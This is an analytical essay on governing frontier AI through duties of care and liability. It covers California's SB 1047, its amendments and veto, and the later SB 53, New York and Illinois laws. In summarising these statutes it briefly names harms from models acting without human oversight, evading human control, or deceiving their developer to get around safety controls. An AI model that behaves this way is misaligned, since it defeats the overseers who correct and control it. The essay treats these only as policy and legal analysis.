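# Governing frontier AI through duties of care and liability instead of licensing

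## Three ways to govern frontier AI: licensing, standards and liability

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their models could do serious damage, for instance by helping an attacker write malicious software, and governments have roughly three tools for reducing the danger. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. Under a standards regime, a developer must meet published technical or procedural requirements, and a regulator checks that it does, but it doesn't need permission for each model. Under liability, a developer pays for harm after it happens, in most cases only if it failed to take reasonable care, and no official approves or inspects the model in advance.

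Governments often use licensing, standards and liability together in one industry. An American drug company needs approval for each new medicine and must follow manufacturing standards that inspectors enforce, and injured patients may still be able to sue it. The debate over frontier AI is about how much liability could achieve by itself.

That argument developed in Washington in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate the most capable models and suggested an agency to license them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, counts that hearing among the calls to require a licence for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law in which an independent oversight body would grant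 licences and audit the companies that applied for them. In November Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, told a Senate forum on AI that "duty of care has worked in other areas" and seemed to suit AI fairly well. *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?*, a commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason, took this as a hint that Schumer preferred the courts to a licensing agency, and welcomed it. One remark at a forum is weak evidence of a legislative plan. Licensing and liability can also be combined, since Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to be liable for the harm their models did as well as licensed.

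### Licensing and standards

Under a licensing regime, a statute gives an agency the power to refuse permission to train or release a frontier model. The agency sets the conditions, the developer applies with evidence that it meets them, such as test results and security plans, and officials decide before training or release. A company that proceeds without a licence breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. The developer has to show that the model is safe, and it cannot proceed while the evidence is unclear.

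That default is attractive if a mistake would be irreversible, but it requires a great deal of the agency. Guha and colleagues assessed licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They thought it hard to write one safety standard for models with very different uses, expected trouble with supervision and enforcement, and warned that heavy rules could entrench the largest companies. They also doubted that licensing would always control the right thing. Much of the advice about pathogens that alarmed people in 2023 was already on Wikipedia, they argued, and a would-be bioterrorist also needs a laboratory and raw materials, which a licence for language models does not control. The Wikipedia comparison is specific to the models of 2023, but any rule that officials write in advance could regulate the wrong thing.

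In a standards regime, the regulator sets requirements, inspects companies or demands documents from them, and fines those that fall short, even if no harm has resulted. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules give companies more certainty, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules over time.

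A principle as loose as "safe and secure" reads much like a duty of care, but the two differ in who decides what they require, and when. A regulator can tell a developer that its testing is inadequate before any harm occurs, whereas a court can do so only once somebody has brought a case, which under ordinary accident law means after the harm.

### What liability means in law

In the United States, liability for accidents comes mainly from tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue those who wronged them. Judges have made most of its rules, which differ from state to state. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, or damage that person's property. This duty applied to frontier developers before any legislature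 had mentioned AI.

Failing in a duty of care is negligence, and a plaintiff who alleges negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues' article, researchers at a company test a new model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and destroys property. The owner of a ruined machine would argue that the company owed care to people whose computers a leak could foreseeably reach (duty) and that its containment fell below what a reasonable company would have used (breach). She would then have to show that this worm wrecked her machine and that proper containment would have held it (causation), and that she lost something the law compensates (damage). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's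 *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the plaintiff has to establish every element, so failing to prove any one of them defeats the claim.

Courts decide what the vague standard of "reasonable care" requires by consulting precedent and expert opinion. If the defendant broke a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, they often treat that as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also give considerable weight to a failure to follow the industry's own standards. But a company that complied with every regulation may still have been negligent, unless a legislature has provided otherwise. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect tort law to strengthen safety standards where they exist, since a company that ignores them risks damages on top of any fine.

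The hardest cases involve a third party. Suppose a developer releases a model without decent safeguards and a criminal uses it to build the worm. Courts now tend to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which will be hard to argue for companies that have publicly warned of such misuse. Yet some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could split over AI in the same way.

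Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it breached no duty of care. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the law reserves this treatment mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Building frontier AI might qualify one day, because few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to add activities to this category. They also usually don't apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control, as a model does when a company publishes it for anyone to download.

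Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. According to FindLaw, it helped revive strict liability in the twentieth century after a long period dominated by negligence. Lawyers still often call it "strict", but in practice it mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. It also applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software does, and most of it suggested that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

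In all these forms of liability, the victim sues and collects the damages. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state or of the federal government, can also sue a company for violating a statute and ask the court for a civil penalty, which goes to the government. No injured person has to come forward, and the legislature can write the statute so that no injury is required. Damages depend on the size of the loss, while a penalty depends on the scale set in the statute and may be far lower. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets harmed people sue under the statute themselves. Without it, they have to rely on the attorney general's willingness to act or on ordinary tort law. Two bills with the same wording about reasonable care can therefore expose companies to very different legal risks.

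### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from a shipping accident. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept an attendant on board. Hand reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Care is required when

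B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare B with how much the precaution lowers the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability).

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a $40 million precaution would cut the chance that a model causes a $100 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from $200 million (0.2% of $100 billion) to $100 million. Because the precaution costs less than the $100 million reduction in expected loss, a reasonable developer would take it, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

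Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, does the same calculation for a restaurant. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, which makes them worth $3,000. Restaurant fires are common enough that people know roughly how likely they are, but there is no record of $100 billion AI accidents from which to estimate a figure like 0.2%. The result is sensitive to such estimates. If the precaution lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would be worth only $30 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. A jury might have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by much more than that.

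If the numbers are right and the courts work perfectly, both negligence and strict liability lead the developer to take the precaution. Under negligence, the developer can expect to pay $200 million in damages if it skips the precaution, but if it spends $40 million to take it, it is no longer liable. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution has the same expected cost of $200 million, while taking it brings the total to $140 million, including expected damages from the remaining risk.

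The two rules differ in who bears that remaining risk. Under negligence, the public bears the last $100 million of expected loss. Suppose the model would bring its developer $90 million before the cost of the precaution and benefit nobody else. A careful developer facing only negligence would go ahead and make $50 million, although society as a whole would be $50 million worse off. Strict liability would have stopped the project. Shavell's 2008 survey describes this as a general weakness of negligence: courts judge how carefully people do something, but seldom whether they do too much of it. It gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to fit into the standard. This weakness matters a good deal for frontier AI, where some of the most important choices are whether and how soon to train a more powerful model.

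### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor who studies the economics of law, set out the standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The framework has four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell developed the reasoning behind them in companion papers and later surveys.

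Regulation and liability differ first in whose knowledge they rely on. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each company knows how much harm it might do, while the regulator knows only the spread of possible harms across companies. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard that suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each company applies its own knowledge. This seems to favour liability for frontier AI, because Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

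The point is weaker for a duty of reasonable care than for strict liability. Under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out what the right precaution was, which generally requires knowing how much each level of care reduces the risk. A judge or jury may know less about that than a specialist agency would. Regulators may also know things that companies do not. In an extension of the 1983 model, the regulator has such information about the danger and can correct companies that underestimate it. A government might be in that position if it has classified knowledge of weapons or access to test results from several competing laboratories.

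The second condition is the ability to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, calls an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and notes that large firms can be judgment-proof as well as individuals. Such a firm has too little reason to be careful because it disregards the part of the loss it could never pay. For the $100 billion harm in the example, this condition tends to favour regulation, which does not depend on the firm's wealth in the same way. The condition hardly matters for a $10 million harm caused by a large developer.

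The third condition concerns whether victims sue. They may not know who hurt them, or the harm may be spread so thinly over so many people that nobody finds it worth suing. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, and she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose it was. Election interference may leave no individual with an injury that a court would compensate. Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay only one time in five when it is at fault. The expected damages for skipping the precaution then drop from $200 million to $40 million, and the developer no longer gains by taking care. Under strict liability, it already stops gaining when it expects to pay two times in five, because the precaution only halves its liability instead of ending it.

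Courts can in principle make up the shortfall with larger awards. If a defendant pays one time in five, damages of five times the harm restore the incentive. For a $100 billion harm, that means a $500 billion award, which makes the second condition harder to meet. Causation is also hard to prove. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the loss. In the example, the precaution would have prevented exactly half of the accidents that happen without it, so the plaintiff falls just short on those odds alone and would need evidence about how this particular accident happened.

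Shavell's last consideration is administrative cost, where liability has an advantage because nobody spends anything on enforcement until something goes wrong. In the restaurant example, suppose it costs $500 to check for sprinklers. An inspector spends that on every restaurant, but a court checks only after a fire, which happens to 1% of restaurants with sprinklers, so the average cost is $5. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Estimates that Shavell cites put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Reason defends the courts with national totals, $443 billion for the tort system in 2020 against $1.9 trillion for federal regulation, but a business lobby and a free-market think tank produced those figures, and they cover the whole economy, so they reveal little about a handful of AI companies. With so few developers to inspect, and so much at stake in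 each model, the saving from not inspecting is probably small. In the base example, a regulator could spend up to $60 million checking that one precaution and society would still come out ahead.

The 1983 model puts two of these considerations, the ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, into a single expression. A company that faces strict liability alone picks the level of spending on care, x, that makes

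x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

as small as possible. Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The term min(h, y) is whichever of the last two is smaller. If q is 1 and the company can pay for everything, the expression equals the true cost to society and liability alone gives the best result. If q or y is very low, regulation alone does as well as any combination, because the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to what the regulator already requires. Between those extremes the best policy is to use both. The regulator sets a minimum, lower than it would choose if it were acting alone, and liability pushes the more dangerous companies above it.

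The same frontier model may enable both a fraud that costs one customer a few thousand dollars and a worm that disables hospitals across a continent, and Shavell's four conditions favour different tools for each. Shavell thought the division in American law at the time was broadly rational, with liability mainly governing ordinary accidents and the state directly constraining many large hazards to health and the environment. The conditions also leave out politics and timing. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that companies may find one agency easier to influence than courts in many states, although industries have lobbied for changes to tort law as well. Courts can adapt the standard of reasonable care to a new technology without waiting for anyone to rewrite a rule, but they may take years to do it, and most viable claims settle before a judge can say what the law requires.

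Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. But they thought it unclear whether or when the United States would have adequate regulation, especially since that would probably require an act of Congress. They argued that tort law could help fill the gap in the meantime, especially if state or federal legislators adapted it to frontier AI.

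## California's SB 1047: a duty of reasonable care enforced by the attorney general

California's legislature tried to make that adaptation in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups as sponsors. The bill would have given developers of the largest models a statutory duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, enforced by the state's attorney general. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No court ever interpreted the bill, and some of its wording can be read in more than one way. The text changed substantially between March and August, above all on whether the state could punish a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

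### The models and harms it covered

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which examined the bill in June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the threshold was meant for future models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation. Only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation, so a model that was cheap to train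 would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was.

Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was harm on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The fourth was any other harm of comparable severity.

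The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which partly answers the complaint that models only repeat what is on Wikipedia. It also excluded harm that the developer's model had neither caused nor "materially enabled".

### What developers had to do

Before training began, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and tests, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications to the model, and state when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish it, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets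 and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. But the bill left most of the contents to the developer. It mainly required protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same duties applied before the developer used the model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

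From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. Developers would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year afterwards, and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. None of these documents would have needed official approval, so a developer that judged its own model safe could have released it the same day.

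### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill originally provided for much more official supervision. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. If it could not make the determination, it had to implement all applicable guidance from the division and federal standards officials, as well as industry best practices, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

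The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly committee accepted the point in June and removed the mechanism, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". The committee's version required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers still had to certify their compliance to the division under penalty of perjury. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model.

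In practice, these rules would have come close to licensing by private firms. The division would have accredited the auditors, and releasing a model without an auditor's certificate would have been illegal. No official would have approved a model, however, and the committee insisted that the rules did not amount to a state licensing regime.

Most of these provisions were gone by the end of August. Calvin explains the main changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. The Government Operations Agency took over three of the division's jobs: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which the June version had created to supervise the division, grew from five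 members to nine, but its main remaining task was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The final text required developers to undergo an annual audit but no longer required a certificate before release.

Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law. Reasonable assurance concerns how confident anyone can be that the model is safe, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose a company runs the best tests available and finds nothing, but specialists agree that such tests miss many dangerous capabilities. The company has probably taken reasonable care, but it would be much harder to argue that it has reasonable assurance, even though the June version specified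 that the phrase did not mean certainty. The immaturity of safety testing was a reason to hold the model back under the earlier wording, but the developer could use it as an excuse under the later one.

The change was less complete than it looks, because the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. As written, that ban depends on how dangerous the model is rather than how careful the developer was. But a court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have known, which would have brought the ban closer to a reasonable care standard.

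### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Several of the August changes matched requests that Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had made to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23. As the bill then stood, the state could seek large penalties from a company whose protocol was inadequate, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, and first applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might well demand the wrong things.

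Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. A company would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but could decide its contents. If shortcomings in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability for the damage, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers owe a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, because they can in principle train an AI system to refuse. It accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, since the maker has no realistic way to prevent it.

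The proposal relies on Shavell's point that companies know their own risks best. Anthropic thought the approach should appeal even to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could ignore the risk "at their own peril". This is the proposal's weakest point, because the public would be in peril too. A company that wrongly thinks a catastrophe is impossible expects to pay no damages for one, so the threat of liability does not make it more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in lighter supervision, although the liability it asked for would apply to itself.

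The final text met its requests unevenly:

| Anthropic's request in July | Did the final text meet it? |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | In part: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions were available for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
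| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency inherited some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Yes, with full access for the attorney general |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | In part: the bill no longer mentioned deletion, but did not mention secure storage either |
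| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

In one respect, the legislature restricted enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a company that never wrote a safety protocol, whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to order that company to write one, but could seek a fine only if the failure had caused harm or created an imminent risk.

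In a second letter to Newsom, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried about injunctions before any harm had occurred. It also worried that, because auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, clumsy audit rules could bring back enforcement before harm. Anthropic expected more prescriptive rules to make sense once the industry had settled on best practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

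### When the attorney general could sue

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but could seek a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Different rules applied to auditors, cloud companies and retaliation against whistleblowers.

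The penalty clause did not require the harm to reach $500 million, the threshold for most critical harms, so the state could seek a penalty when a developer's breach of duty caused a smaller loss. The state could also recover damages, including punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability onto their customers. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves unreasonably to avoid liability.

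The bill did not make injunctions conditional on harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Injunctions still would not have been automatic, because existing California law, according to Calvin, allows them only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

The bill would have given victims no private right of action, although employees could have asked a court for an order protecting them from retaliation. It would have left ordinary tort law in place, and might have made tort claims easier, because plaintiffs could have cited a breach of the statute and their lawyers could have started from the published protocols and audit reports.

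Suppose that a lab spends $300 million on computing power for a model. In its protocol, the lab promises to spend a month testing whether the model could help someone carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. In February 2026 it runs the tests for only a weekend, sees nothing alarming and releases the model. Six months later no harm has resulted, but the lab has very likely broken its duty to follow its protocol, and probably its duty of reasonable care, so the attorney general has grounds to sue. The attorney general might have learned of the problem from an auditor's report, a whistleblower or the lab's own statement of compliance.

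The attorney general could then demand the unredacted protocol and ask a court to declare that the lab had broken the law, or to order it to repeat the tests or withdraw the model in the meantime. The court would award no damages because no harm had occurred. To obtain a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that releasing a barely tested model was itself an imminent risk or a threat to public safety. The attorney general could argue this if later tests revealed a dangerous capability, but it would be hard to argue if they found nothing, and the lab would then probably pay no fine.

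The June version would have had almost the opposite result, because it allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk but put no such condition on civil penalties. The lab could have been fined $30 million or more for its weak testing alone. Such a fine gives every developer a reason to test properly, whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. An injunction can stop a particular release only if the attorney general learns of the problem in time. The lab would have had up to 30 days after release to submit its statement of compliance, and if it had published the model for anyone to download, no court could have recalled the copies. The attorney general would also have had to assess the tests without the Frontier Model Division, whose jobs included advising on violations.

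If criminals had instead used the model to do $50 million of damage, and better testing would have prevented it, the lab could have owed up to $30 million in penalties as well as the damages. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum first penalty was only about $10 million, or 2% of a $500 million harm. After a catastrophe, the damages would have mattered far more than the penalty, but they would have been limited by what the company could pay.

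### Objections to the bill

Industry groups kept opposing the bill after the amendments. On August 23, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) that called the duty vague. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance that somebody would use it for a critical harm. Release could still be reasonable, because Learned Hand's formula requires only the precautions that are worth their cost. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text adds that the bill clarified developers' existing duty under tort law.

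The bill clarified the standard a little by requiring courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But none of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could do well on all of them and still lose. The comparison with similar developers also reveals little if the whole industry is careless. The Chamber was right that companies would not have known in advance exactly what the law required. Any open-ended standard leaves that uncertainty, and a list of approved tests would have brought back the rigidity that Anthropic complained about.

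The Chamber also compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" if somebody built a dangerous car around their engine. Liability under the bill was not automatic, because the attorney general had to prove a violation and the developer's model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

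The complaint was more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The final text applied the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled, although some critics had feared that developers would have to build a kill switch into every copy. Modification is the harder problem. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). It compared this with leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after modifications using up to nearly a third of the original computing power, as the bill then seemed to require.

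The later move to reasonable care removed any suggestion of a guarantee, but a developer still had to consider how easily others could remove its safeguards. The final text was muddled on this point because its definition of a modified copy, read literally, excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, including the cheap modifications that worried people most, yet developers still had to test for the risks of modification. If a model had truly dangerous capabilities, reasonable care might have meant not publishing it. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, accepted that a company should restrict access to its model if it cannot be confident the model is safe in the wrong hands.

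In a May commentary that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, Weil objected mainly that the bill, then in an earlier and stricter version, imposed too little liability. Weil argued that nobody knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a company could follow every known best practice and still cause a disaster. The state would then struggle to prove a violation, because nobody had thought of a better precaution when the model was released. Weil wanted developers to be strictly liable and to carry insurance, which would give them a reason to invent safer methods instead of matching their competitors. The later switch to reasonable care strengthened this objection, because a developer could now point to its efforts even if they had left everyone unsure about the model. The bill allowed courts to impose strict liability under existing law but did not require it.

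Weil also questioned tying penalties to training costs. These costs are easy to calculate and roughly indicate how large a fine a company would notice, but they may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Two models that cost the same to train would carry the same maximum penalty even if only one could help someone make a weapon.

### Newsom's veto

Some members of Newsom's own party also opposed the bill. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) focused on which models the bill covered, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether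 a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

The first criticism implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. The first is fair because, although the agency could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models. The second applies better to harms such as biased decisions about loans or jobs than to the harms in this bill. A general-purpose chatbot that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most people use it to write emails.

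In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors", and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. In general, he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not discuss reasonable care, the attorney general's powers or whether enforcement should come before or after harm, so the veto is weak evidence against a duty of care as such.

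Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom turned to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and startup founder who had publicly opposed the bill, to work out new guardrails. The group's advice shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That is a harsh description of SB 1047's final text, which left the details of the protocol up to each company, as Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024.

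## State laws that kept disclosure and dropped the duty of care

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. None sets a standard for the plan's quality or forbids releasing a dangerous model. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and New York copied the phrase, but legislative findings do not impose a duty.

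### Whom the laws cover and what they require

Most of the shared wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, but drops that bill's minimum training cost. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has almost no sales must still publish a short report on each model and notify the state of incidents, but the civil penalties in California and New York for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

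Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law does not prescribe any tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". According to the committee, amendments made to address opponents' concerns had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

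The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A cyberattack that a human directs, using a model as a tool, seems to fall outside this definition, though SB 1047 would have covered some such attacks.

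The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model caused $50 million in damage but injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

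The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final text) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives routine incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
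| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

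The Illinois penalty figures come from Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). The state's main addition is an audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and the developer publishes a redacted report. Anthropic had worried that auditors under SB 1047 would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. An Illinois auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own plan, which is easier but won't reveal much if the plan is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper.

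### How New York lost its bar on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included release to customers and most internal use.

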